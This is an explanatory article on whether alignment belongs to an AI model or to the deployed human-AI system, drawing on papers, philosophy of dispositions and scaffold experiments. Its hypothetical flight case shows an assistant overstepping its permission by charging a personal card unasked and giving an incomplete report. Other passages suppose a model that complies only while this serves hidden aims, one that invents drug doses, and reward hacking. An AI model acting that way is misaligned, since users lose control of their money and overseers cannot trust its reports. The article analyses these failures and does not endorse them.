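# Whether alignment belongs to an AI model or to the whole human-AI system

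## What can be called aligned: a model, a product or a group of people using one

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence act as people intend. Researchers disagree about what the word "aligned" describes. Many apply it to a model, the trained network at the core of an AI product, and look for alignment in that network's goals and outputs. Others apply it to the whole system, including the software around the model, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The choice affects what developers test before release and where they look when something goes wrong.

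*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight to a conference. The assistant finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company's account, but the account has expired. The traveller's own card is saved on the booking page, and the assistant charges it without asking. It reports only that the flight is booked, so the traveller has the right flight but does not know who paid for it.

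The fault could lie in at least four places. The instruction did not mention payment. The permissions let the software reach a card that nobody had approved for business travel. The screen confirmed the booking but left out the one fact the traveller would have wanted to check. The model carried on when the account did not work, though it could have stopped to ask. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the charge or at least revealed it, so a successful fix in one place does not prove that the fault lay there.

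Long and Chilton conclude that the assistant mistook permission to book for permission to choose how to pay. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safety by design, separates model-level failures, which concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which are weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. The flight booking was both kinds of failure, because the assistant read its task too broadly and had access to the card.

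### The parts of the system

The *model* is the trained network, identified by its weights, the numbers fixed by training. In the flight case, the model chose a particular card based on the contents of a booking page. *Scaffolding* is the software around the model: its standing instructions, its memory of earlier trips, the documents it can retrieve, the tools it uses to open web pages, and the permissions that limit those tools. The *interface* is the part of the scaffolding that a user sees and acts through. It determines what the traveller can ask for, watch, check and stop. The model may have written the confirmation message, but the interface determines whether a receipt appears next to it.

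The *deployment context* is who uses the system, for what task, and under whose supervision and rules. Here that means an employee on a business trip, an employer with an expenses policy, and perhaps a finance officer who reads the receipts. A *deployed system* is the model, its scaffolding and its deployment context together. This division follows *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which treats deployed behaviour as a function of the three parts.

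*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international conference of scientists, draws the boundary elsewhere. Its glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. This includes the booking software but not the traveller or the finance officer. The glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying "AI" to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, without specifying whether "AI" means the model or the system. According to a note beneath the definition, different authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *AI Safety* deliberately leaves the boundary open. An agent that one team assures as a complete system, scaffolding included, can become a component of a larger system. For example, a travel company's finished assistant becomes one component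 among several when an employer connects it to an expenses system.

### Two definitions of alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he more specifically called this "intent alignment". The definition depends on the AI's motive, not on whether it succeeds. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it thought the person liked apples. Better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

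The flight booking is hard to classify under Christiano's definition because the same charge has two possible explanations. The model may have wrongly guessed that the traveller would rather have the seat than wait, in which case the assistant was aligned. Or it may have registered that the traveller would object and left the card out of its report in order to finish the task, in which case the assistant was misaligned. The bank statement, the log of clicks and the confirmation message would be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine the model's internal workings or watch it in other situations, for instance when a user asks outright which card it used. The failure to ask the traveller is some evidence of misalignment, since on Christiano's account an aligned assistant also tries to ask questions when the person would want it to, weighing the importance of the decision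 against the nuisance of an interruption. However, an aligned assistant can also misjudge when to ask.

Critics of the definition object that nobody can say where the line falls between a program that misunderstands a person's wishes and one that pursues something else. They add that the answer may depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the program. Christiano conceded from the start that the definition was imprecise and that it was unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine.

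Long and Chilton define alignment as an ongoing process in which people and AI systems develop, maintain and repair a shared understanding, appropriate agency and calibrated reliance. Appropriate agency means that each side decides what it ought to decide. Calibrated reliance means that the user accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Under this definition, the booking went wrong whatever the model's motive was, because the traveller and the assistant had never settled who decides about payment, and the traveller ended up with a false belief about what had happened.

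The charge would have been unobjectionable if the same model had asked before using the same personal card, and the traveller had agreed to use it once and claim the money back. Long and Chilton add that if the assistant proposes that card on later trips and the traveller keeps accepting for convenience, a temporary workaround becomes a routine in which an employee regularly advances money to the firm. Alignment in their sense can therefore lapse over several trips while the model's weights stay the same.

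The two definitions apply to different things. Christiano's describes a relation between an AI and a person. "An AI" could mean the whole booking product rather than just the model's weights, but the definition requires the AI to be trying to do something, and in the flight case only the model could plausibly be trying. Long and Chilton's definition describes interactions over time, so a model that nobody has used yet is neither aligned nor misaligned in their sense. If a model tries to do what the user wants but the product's screen shows the user too little information, the model can meet Christiano's definition while the interaction fails Long and Chilton's.

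In the reverse case, a model with aims of its own asks politely, reports fully and accepts every correction, but only for as long as this serves those aims. This still does not meet Long and Chilton's definition, because the user's trust does not match what the system would do in other circumstances, though nothing in the interaction would reveal the mismatch.

Alignment can also belong to a group. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment across a population of humans and AIs, one problem area at a time. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. For the traveller, the finance officer and the assistant, one problem area is payment. Both humans want the company to pay, while the assistant tries to pay with whichever card works. If those goals are incompatible, the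 assistant conflicts with each human, so two of the three possible pairs are in conflict and the score is 2/3. All three agree on the choice of flight, so the score there is 0. If everyone attaches full importance to both areas, the average score is 1/3.

A score of this kind does not single out the AI, since a traveller and a finance officer who disagree about expenses would score 1 with no machine involved. Kierans and colleagues regard this as a strength because they think understanding AI alignment first requires grappling with the difficulty of aligning humans. However, it also means that a high score is not evidence against any particular model.

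### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

Researchers who look beyond the model often call their approach "sociotechnical". The idea goes back to a study of British coal mining, Trist and Bamforth's *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). This mechanised method split mining into single-task jobs and moved coordination from the miners to supervisors. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), Trist recalls that Bamforth, a former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a different arrangement. In a new seam, small groups were swapping roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual troubles.

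Trist concluded that machinery does not dictate how people must work with it, and that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other. The account is a participant's recollection from some thirty years later. It gives no output figures for the seam, and working conditions there differed from those in the rest of the pit. It is also a limited precedent for current arguments about AI, because coal-cutting machinery has no goals of its own to consider.

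Alignment researchers have since used "sociotechnical" in different ways. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use it for the large scale, where institutions, market power and historic inequalities shape AI and are shaped by it. They coin "socioaffective" for the small scale of one user's relationship with one system. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, take sociotechnical alignment to concern the social desirability of AI behaviour, and they surveyed how language processing researchers handle it. They filtered 37,260 English abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 by keyword and topic, which left 790 papers, and then three annotators read the titles and abstracts to narrow these to 281.

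The largest group in that corpus, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising a model against data on people's preferences. Another 66 papers concern values, morals or culture, 45 measure or reduce bias, 32 deal with safety constraints such as refusing harmful requests, and 25 deal with fitting responses to particular users. When the annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align, they most often chose the label "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in the full text, and the survey covers a single archive of language-processing research. Even so, much of the work called "sociotechnical" in this field studies a model's outputs, and only a minority takes up Trist's question about the fit between people and equipment.

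### The system view and the model view

The *system view* holds that alignment is a property of the deployed system, so a model alone is neither aligned nor misaligned. Its adherents point out that people never use a model on its own. The traveller used a model with particular tools, permissions and a particular screen, and whether the result matched the traveller's intentions depended on all of them. Adherents still see value in work on models. Long and Chilton call the model-centred framing necessary but increasingly insufficient. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the properties of models remain genuine targets of evaluation. Part of their position is that tests of a model do not by themselves justify conclusions about a deployment. Someone could accept that claim about evidence and still believe that models have goals, good or bad, before anyone deploys them.

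The *model view* holds that a model's own goals and abilities limit what any system built on it can be. Its adherents can accept that scaffolding changes behaviour, often a great deal. But if the model in the flight case puts finishing the booking above the traveller's wishes, removing the saved card blocks only one way of doing this, and the designers must foresee every other way the model might find. If the model cannot reliably tell a company account from a personal one, a rule about which to use will not help much. On this view, the model's limits matter more as it becomes more capable and its work becomes harder for the people checking it to follow.

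Stated like this, the two views conflict less than their slogans do, because a deployed system can depend on all its parts while one part limits what the others can achieve. The disagreement that matters in practice is about how far good scaffolding and supervision can make up for a model with bad goals or poor judgement.

### Alignment and safety

Some of the disagreement comes from treating alignment and safety as the same thing. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have confused the two. In engineering terms, Khlaaf writes, value alignment is a kind of system requirement, which states what a system should do to satisfy somebody's intent. Safety is the absence of harm to people, the environment or property, and a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm.

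Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must move into the appropriate lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches the correct lane by making another driver brake harder than this meets the first requirement but breaks the second.

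This criticism weakens some definitions of alignment more than others. A passenger who wants to turn left presumably also wants to avoid a crash, and an AI aligned in Christiano's sense would try to respect both wishes. But the criticism still applies when the user is indifferent to other people or means them harm, and when everyone means well but the system makes a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, concentrate on users who mean harm. A phishing email lures its recipient to a malicious page or attachment, but its text may look just like an ordinary work message about a deadline. A model that writes the text without seeing the page cannot tell the difference, and it could refuse every such request only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, for example in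 email scanners. This conclusion is compatible with the model view of alignment, although their title sounds like a direct denial of it. A model that faithfully helps a fraudster is, in Christiano's sense, aligned with the fraudster, but it would be unsafe for everybody else however hard it tried to do what its user wants.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and that training models to refuse such requests is important. They think their argument often applies, though less strongly, to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. The flight booking is closer to these failures than to phishing, because the traveller had no bad purpose for a scanner or filter to catch.

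## The argument that a model alone does not settle how an AI behaves

Vishwarupe and colleagues put the starting point of the system view, that people never use a model on its own, into a formula:

*B = f(M, S, C)*

*B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding, *C* is the deployment context, and *f* is whatever process turns these last three into behaviour. Nobody can write *f* out for a real product, but the argument only requires that behaviour can change when one of the three changes and the other two stay the same.

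The three do not make separate contributions that can be added up. Suppose a hospital instructs its assistant to ask about allergies before answering. The assistant will do so only if its model follows instructions, so the instruction has no general effect that could be credited to the scaffolding. Vishwarupe and colleagues found this pattern among three real models, where instructions that greatly changed one model's answers had no detectable effect on another's.

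### Two clinics with the same weights

The argument's main illustration is two hypothetical medical services built on the same model weights. Clinic A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Clinic B adds scaffolding that requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medicines and known allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks both clinics about an interaction between two drugs, Clinic A's assistant answers the question as asked, while Clinic B's assistant points out what patient information is missing and gives no definite answer until it has it.

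Neither clinic's AI behaves better in every case. A pharmacist who has the patient's file open and wants one general fact will lose time at clinic B. A patient at home who takes a third medicine and doesn't think to mention it could be harmed at clinic A. The user is part of the deployment context, so the same model in the same scaffolding can serve one user well and another badly.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use a statistical idea called identifiability to reach their conclusion. A quantity is identifiable from a certain kind of data if different values of it would produce different data. Suppose a traveller puts two suitcases on a scale together and reads 30 kilograms. The cases might weigh 10 and 20 kilograms, or 15 each. The separate weights are not identifiable from the total, even with a more accurate scale, because every way of dividing the 30 kilograms gives the same reading.

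In the medical example, the unknown quantity is how each clinic's assistant behaves, and the data are the results of tests on the model alone. Call those results *T(M)*. Suppose an evaluator had a method *g* for converting them into a description of deployed behaviour. Both clinics use the same model, so the method would start from the same results and give the same description for both:

*B(clinic A) = g(T(M)) = B(clinic B)*

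But the two clinics' assistants behave differently, so no such method exists, and more tests of the same kind will not create one. To know how a clinic's assistant behaves, an evaluator must also examine the scaffolding and the context, hold them fixed, or show that they make no difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a claim about alignment at one level needs evidence from that level. They distinguish four levels: the properties that training gives to the weights, a model's responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a multi-turn conversation, and the behaviour of a whole system inside a workflow with policies and supervisors. Most of the influential tests score responses to fixed inputs. A high score for truthfulness is therefore evidence that a model gives truthful answers under those conditions, but it does not show that clinic A is safe for patients.

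One objection is that fixed inputs let laboratories compare their models, whereas every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that current practice often favours comparability over measuring the right thing. They suggest testing different models inside the same few scaffolds, which would keep some comparability. The results would not necessarily apply to a product with its own scaffolding.

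Under this argument, tests of a model may still exclude some kinds of behaviour, even though they cannot show which of the remaining kinds a particular clinic will get. Similarly, if the traveller knows that the two suitcases weigh 30 kilograms together and that neither weighs more than 23, then neither can weigh less than 7. How much the tests exclude depends on the available scaffolding. For example, a model that cannot read Portuguese will handle Portuguese medical records poorly unless somebody connects it to a translation tool.

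Tests of clinic B's scaffolding alone would not reveal how its system behaves either, because a model that ignored the instruction to ask questions might answer much as clinic A's does. Non-identifiability is therefore a reason to test the combination that people will use, not to look for alignment in the scaffolding instead of the model.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is better evidence for testing systems where people use them than for the formula itself, because such a gap can come from faulty validation as well as from differences between settings.

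### What the model cannot see

The clinic argument is about what an evaluator can learn about a deployment by testing a model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what information a model can get about its own situation while people use it. In their phishing example, the email is ordinary and the harmful part is a linked page that the model never receives.

Suppose a marketing manager and a fraudster ask a model, in exactly the same words, to write an email containing a link. The manager's link leads to a product page and the fraudster's to a page that steals passwords. The right response is to help the manager and refuse the fraudster, but even a more intelligent model could not tell them apart from identical text. Refusing at random does not help. If the model refuses a proportion *p* of these requests, on average it turns away *p* of the honest senders and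 helps 1 − *p* of the fraudsters, so the two error rates add up to 100% whatever *p* is. For example, if 10 of 1,000 identical requests come from fraudsters, a model that refuses half will on average turn away 495 honest people and still write 5 phishing emails.

The model could ask where the link goes, but a fraudster would lie, or would leave the link out and add it later. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that an adversary decides how much of the context the model gets. In the clinics, by contrast, patients usually gain by mentioning their allergies, and in the flight booking, the model had access to both the expired account and the saved personal card. In those two cases a model had, or could get, the information it needed to follow a good rule, by asking about allergies or by asking before it charged someone else.

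Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model asked to write an essay also has no information about whether the essay is homework.

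These cases are less clear-cut than phishing. A person who works through all the steps of growing a pathogen will probably ask some revealing questions, and a request for 500 emails in the style of a bank's help desk is suspicious in itself. The argument holds fully only when the good and bad requests are identical, because any clue in the text gives the model something to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to explain why misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to prevent at the time. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and perhaps a real attack to compare them with. Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2024 that AI working in real time was no match for patient human analysts. Progress in AI could make that judgement outdated, but the argument about missing information would still apply.

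Their exception for sexual images of children fits the same reasoning, since no context hidden from the model could make such a request acceptable. They also make an exception for reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot see whether the subject consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused all emails.

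This correction shows that costs matter as well as information. Suppose that a fraction *q* of some indistinguishable requests are harmful, that each harmful one does damage *H* if the model complies, and that each honest one is worth *V*. Refusing all of them is better than accepting all of them when

*qH > (1 − q)V*

If one request in a hundred is harmful, refusing all of them is worthwhile only when the harmful request does more than 99 times as much damage as an honest request does good. Developers who block nude images have in effect decided that the damage is that large, and they can then train the model to refuse, but hardly anyone would decide the same about email.

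Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the harm caused by people relying too much on flawed models for medical or legal advice, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding it. The two clinics are at least partly examples of this harm. Someone who accepts the whole phishing argument could therefore still learn a good deal about clinic A by testing how often its model gets drug interactions wrong.

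Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI law and policy, replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agreed with several points in the original argument but objected to its general claim. By "sometimes a model property", O'Keefe means that changing the model is sometimes a sensible way to make AI safer. Other measures belong in the system or in how people deploy it, and choosing between them takes judgement in each case.

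The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think that aligning models is useful. O'Keefe's point is about where to intervene, not what safety is a property of. Training a model could be the best way to improve safety even if safety always depends on both the model and its surroundings.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were describing their position in terms of priorities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours a broad range of defences against AI risks, with alignment as "only one part". It calls societal resilience the most neglected part and argues for making it central. Because the three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they look for protections beyond aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. O'Keefe could accept most of this, because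 it does not depend on whether safety is a property of models.

### Fragile glasses and aligned models

A defender of the model view can accept that the two clinics behave differently and still hold that their model has an alignment of its own. In principle, a language model can be described completely by a rule *m*, which gives the probability of every possible output text for every possible input text. Clinic A supplies a question, *q*. Clinic B supplies its instructions, *i*, followed by the same question. The output probabilities *m(q)* and *m(i, q)* differ because the inputs differ, but *m* is the same in both places. On this description, clinic B's scaffolding changed the model's input without changing how the model would respond to any given input.

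Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. The standard example is fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a glass vase that seems to be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. The vase has that structure whether or not anyone drops it, just as a model has its weights whether or not a particular situation arises. If a model would deceive a user whenever it could do so undetected, it has that disposition now, even if it has never had the opportunity.

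In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis credits C. B. Martin with showing that a fragile thing cannot be defined simply as one that would break if struck. In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer grows fond of a fragile glass and resolves that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from being fragile. The glass would not break if struck, yet its structure is identical to that of other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis assumes that exact copies under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and that its protection comes from a disposition of the sorcerer.

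Lewis also gives an example without a sorcerer. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will get hurt, because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. The danger comes from what his brother is like, so Lewis does not want to say that Willie himself has a dangerous disposition.

Developers often make exact copies of a model's weights. The models in the two clinics are such copies, so on Lewis's principle they have the same dispositions. Suppose that a hospital installs a filter that catches every dangerous dose its model proposes. The filter keeps the patients safe, as Willie's brother keeps him safe. A copy of the model in a hospital without the filter would propose the same doses, and they might reach patients. The model view draws much of its practical force from this possibility, because weights can be moved without the surroundings that made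 them safe.

Unlike the sorcerer, a filter leaves the model unchanged and stops its output afterwards. It works more like an antidote to a poison. Some philosophers hold that a poison taken with its antidote is still disposed to kill, and that the antidote masks this disposition. Lewis prefers to define a poison as something disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote, but he suspects that the two accounts may only describe the same facts in different ways. Either account would fit the model in the hospital.

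Lewis then repairs the definition. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has some internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The property must also be everything that the thing itself contributes to the cause. For a model, the obvious candidate is the weights. To find out how a model is disposed to respond, a tester keeps the weights fixed, supplies the input and records the output. This gives a clear meaning to statements about what a model would do in situations it has not yet faced.

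However, on Lewis's account, systems can have dispositions just as models can. He says that he and a coloured disc, considered as a two-part system, are disposed to produce a sensation of yellow in him when they come together. A model and its scaffolding can have joint dispositions in the same way. Defenders of the system view can therefore accept that models have dispositions, but they need to argue that the dispositions worth calling "aligned" belong only to whole systems.

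The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's view that not all dispositions are internal partly supports this argument. An object is vulnerable if something could easily harm it, but it stops being vulnerable when somebody builds a fortress around it, even though nothing inside the object has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether all dispositions are internal. If McKitrick is right, some descriptions of an AI may depend on its surroundings and others on the model alone. "Open to misuse by fraudsters" resembles vulnerability, since a model can stop being open to misuse when only vetted staff can reach it. "Inclined to invent a dose rather than admit ignorance" resembles fragility, since a copy of the weights would have the same inclination anywhere.

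Under Christiano's definition, which depends on the AI's motive, alignment is partly a property of the model and partly a property of the whole human-AI system. The model's weights alone may determine whether it tries to serve whoever is using it, but whether it is aligned with a particular person can change when someone else starts using it.

Calling a model aligned also requires deciding which inputs matter and how much, since almost any capable model will probably respond badly to some inputs and well to others. Similarly, people who call a glass fragile have some range of ordinary knocks in mind, since any glass will break under a sledgehammer and none will break under a feather. For a model, the natural choice is the inputs it will meet in use, which depend on the scaffolding and the users. The rule *m* belongs to the model, but a judgement that the rule is a good one depends partly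 on where people will use it. This seems a better answer for the system view than denying that models have dispositions, though it is weaker when a model does badly across nearly every range of inputs anyone might choose.

The phishing case exposes a different weakness in the comparison with glass. A tester who knew *m* completely could predict that the model will write an email when it receives the request *x*, and this would be as much a fact about the model as fragility is about a glass. But no change to the rule would make the model help the manager and refuse the fraudster, because both sent *x*. There is a fact about what each model would do, but it does not follow that any model could have the disposition people want. A mail system whose scanner checks the linked page can be disposed to stop only the fraudulent emails, but a model that receives only the request cannot.

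Someone might still call the model harmful because its emails contribute to fraud. Two of Lewis's cases bear on this. HIV kills mainly by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and everyone calls it lethal. In the other case, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and tears the dish apart. Whether this makes the dish fragile is much less clear. Lewis concludes that some words for dispositions cover indirect effects and others may not. "Safe" presumably covers them, because people who want safety care about the damage however it comes about. "Aligned" in Christiano's sense does not, because it concerns what the AI is trying to do.

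### Three claims about a model's surroundings

Much of the argument between the two views can be restated in terms of a model's *reachable behaviour*. This is the range of behaviour that the model can show across all the scaffolding and contexts that people could feasibly put around it. In the notation of Vishwarupe and colleagues, it is the set of all values of *f(M, S, C)* for one fixed *M* and every feasible *S* and *C*. Three claims about this set are easy to confuse:

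1. *Variation*: for a fixed model, behaviour varies with the surroundings.
2. *Rescue*: for every model, some feasible surroundings make its behaviour both acceptable and useful.
3. *No rescue*: for some models, no feasible surroundings do.

The two clinics illustrate how an AI's behaviour can vary with its surroundings. This does not mean that the right surroundings can always correct bad behaviour. In an invented example, a model makes up a plausible drug dose whenever it does not know the correct one. We can assume for now that a hospital has only four feasible ways of using it.

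| Surroundings | What happens | Acceptable? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions go straight to the model | It quickly gives doses, some of them invented | No | Saves time |
| Scaffolding makes the model ask about the patient | It asks good questions, then gives doses, some of them invented | No | Saves time |
| A pharmacist works out every dose independently | The pharmacist's dose replaces the model's | Yes | No |
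| The hospital switches the model off | Staff work as they did before | Yes | No |

The variation claim is true of this model because the outcome differs in every row, but the rescue claim is false because no row is both acceptable and useful. In reality the hospital would look for a fifth option, perhaps a tool that looks up doses in a reference work. If the model used the tool reliably, the hospital would have rescued it. If the model sometimes replaced the reference dose with one of its own, and nobody could easily tell when, the hospital would have to keep looking. More examples of behaviour changing with the surroundings would not show whether the hospital will find an option that works.

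Rescue is the claim that every model has suitable surroundings, and no rescue is the claim that at least one model has none. As long as the words keep the same meaning, exactly one of these claims is true. Variation is compatible with both, so evidence for it cannot decide between them.

The word "useful" is needed because any model is harmless when it is switched off or when a filter discards all its output. Without that word, the rescue claim would be true of every model and therefore uninformative. The pharmacist in the third row shows that a running model can also be useless. A reasonable test is whether the system does the job better with the model than without it, after counting the work of supervision. The answer depends on the job, since a model that nobody should trust with doses might sort appointment letters well.

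"Feasible" also needs a careful definition. A supervisor who already knew the right answer to every question could correct almost any model, so if such a supervisor counts as feasible, almost any model can be rescued. It is also trivial that some models cannot be rescued. A network with random weights produces gibberish, and no scaffolding will get useful medical advice out of it unless another component does the work. The substantive disagreement is about models that are capable of doing the job. Adherents of the model view who think that goals set hard limits believe that even a capable model could have no feasible surroundings in which it was both acceptable and useful.

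Rescue also leaves open who chooses the surroundings, because it requires only that good ones exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing is compatible with it, because a model that writes emails can be acceptable and useful in a marketing department and still help a fraudster elsewhere. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can require certain scaffolding and close the accounts of users who break its rules. Once anyone can download the weights, the fraudster chooses the scaffolding. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that highly capable models will stay widely available, then finding safe surroundings for a model will protect the people who use it there, but the fraudster's targets will still need email scanners.

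## How instructions, tools, memory and other agents change one model's behaviour

Whoever chooses a model's scaffolding also chooses most of the text that the model works from. A model's weights do not record what happens during a session, so each time the model has to act, the software sends it the whole session again as one long input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the step with a formula that simplifies to:

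*response = M(H ⊕ u)*

*M* is the model, *H* is the record of the session so far, *u* is the newest message, and ⊕ means that the software joins *H* and *u*. The software then adds the response to *H*, and the cycle starts again. *M* stays the same throughout, so if the model acts differently on two occasions, either its input was different or chance played a part. Most products let a model choose its words partly at random.

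An agent's input usually has five parts. In the flight-booking case, a change in any of them could alter what the assistant does next:

| Part of the input | In the flight case | A change that could alter the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The employer's rules for the assistant | The employer adds "ask before using another card" |
| Conversation | The traveller's request | The traveller mentions that the company account has expired |
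| Retrieved text | The firm's expenses policy | The search returns an old policy that allowed personal cards |
| Tool results | The contents of the booking page | The page no longer offers the saved card |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier trips | A note says that the traveller once agreed to pay personally |

Tools also determine what the model can do. For example, an assistant without a payment tool can only recommend a card. Small changes can grow over a session, since the result of each step becomes part of the input for the next. All five parts reach the model as text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can look like an order from the employer. Developers mark the standing instructions and train models to give them priority, but this does not always work.

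### One set of instructions, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how changing only the standing instructions affects a model's behaviour. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout the same 15 questions under each of four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set was a plain prompt. Another told the model to ask about anything missing from the question before answering, and a third told it to propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm. The fourth, called the verification scaffold, told it to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer.

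The questions came in equal numbers from medicine, law and technology. Twelve left out information needed for a good answer. The other three were complete, so a model that asked for more details there probably did so by default. Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each transcript 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities: clarifying the request, letting the user steer the method, and helping the user check the answer. The researchers had removed the instructions and shuffled the transcripts, so the coders did not know which instructions the model had been given for each answer. After a first round, the coders discussed their disagreements, tightened the definitions and scored all 180 transcripts again. Where they still differed, the lower score counted.

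These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the twelve incomplete questions:

| Model | Plain prompt | Verification scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 | +1.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Statisticians call this pattern an *interaction effect* because the effect of one factor (the scaffold) depends on another (the model). If the scaffold affected every model similarly, the three changes in the last column would be roughly equal. Their average, +0.28, describes none of the models well.

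The ranking of the models changes too. Llama 4 Scout gave the most help with checking under the plain prompt, but Claude gave the most under the verification scaffold, with the top score in all twelve transcripts. A clinic that chose the best model under the plain prompt and then added the scaffold would have ended up with the wrong model for help with checking.

Llama's fall could be due to chance, because differences as large as those among its four averages would appear about 6% of the time even if the instructions had no effect. It is clearer that the plan-and-confirm instructions did not get Llama to let the user steer, since it scored 0 on this measure in all 60 of its transcripts. The same instructions raised Claude's steering score from 0 to 1.50 and GPT-4o's only from 0.33 to 0.42.

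All four scaffolds consisted only of instructions, so the test provides no evidence about tools, retrieval or memory. Each average covers twelve transcripts, so changing one transcript's score from 0 to 2 shifts the average by 0.17. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may follow instructions more uniformly. No users took part, so the scores measure whether an answer offered help with checking, not whether anyone would have used it.

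GPT-4o's result of zero also applies only to the wording and questions tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues print an illustrative conversation, outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o's reply under a verification scaffold includes a statement of confidence and a recommendation for a blood test. GPT-4o can therefore provide help with checking, though the scaffold did not increase such help in the test.

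A much larger experiment also found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models, which took four safety tests both directly and inside three scaffolds. One scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. On the same questions testing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

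Some of that movement may come from the test format and not from the models' willingness to flatter. Splitting a question usually removed its multiple-choice options before the parts reached the model, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions can by itself shift a score by about 5 to 20 points. The other two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points each. Across the experiment, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of safety test explained 15.1%. Opposite movements such as Claude's and Llama's can cancel out in the 0.5% figure, but it is still good evidence that many scaffolds make little difference to many results.

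A well-aligned model would have to follow useful instructions, such as the clinic's request to list its assumptions, and still refuse instructions that lead to harm. In the 180 transcripts, Claude's answers improved because it followed the scaffold's instructions, while GPT-4o did not follow them, so its answers stayed the same. Behaving the same under any instructions, which someone who holds the model view might expect of a well-aligned model, would therefore have been a defect in these transcripts. Resisting every change in its instructions would keep a model from doing harm at a bad operator's request, but it would also keep a good operator from correcting the model.

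### Grok in July 2025

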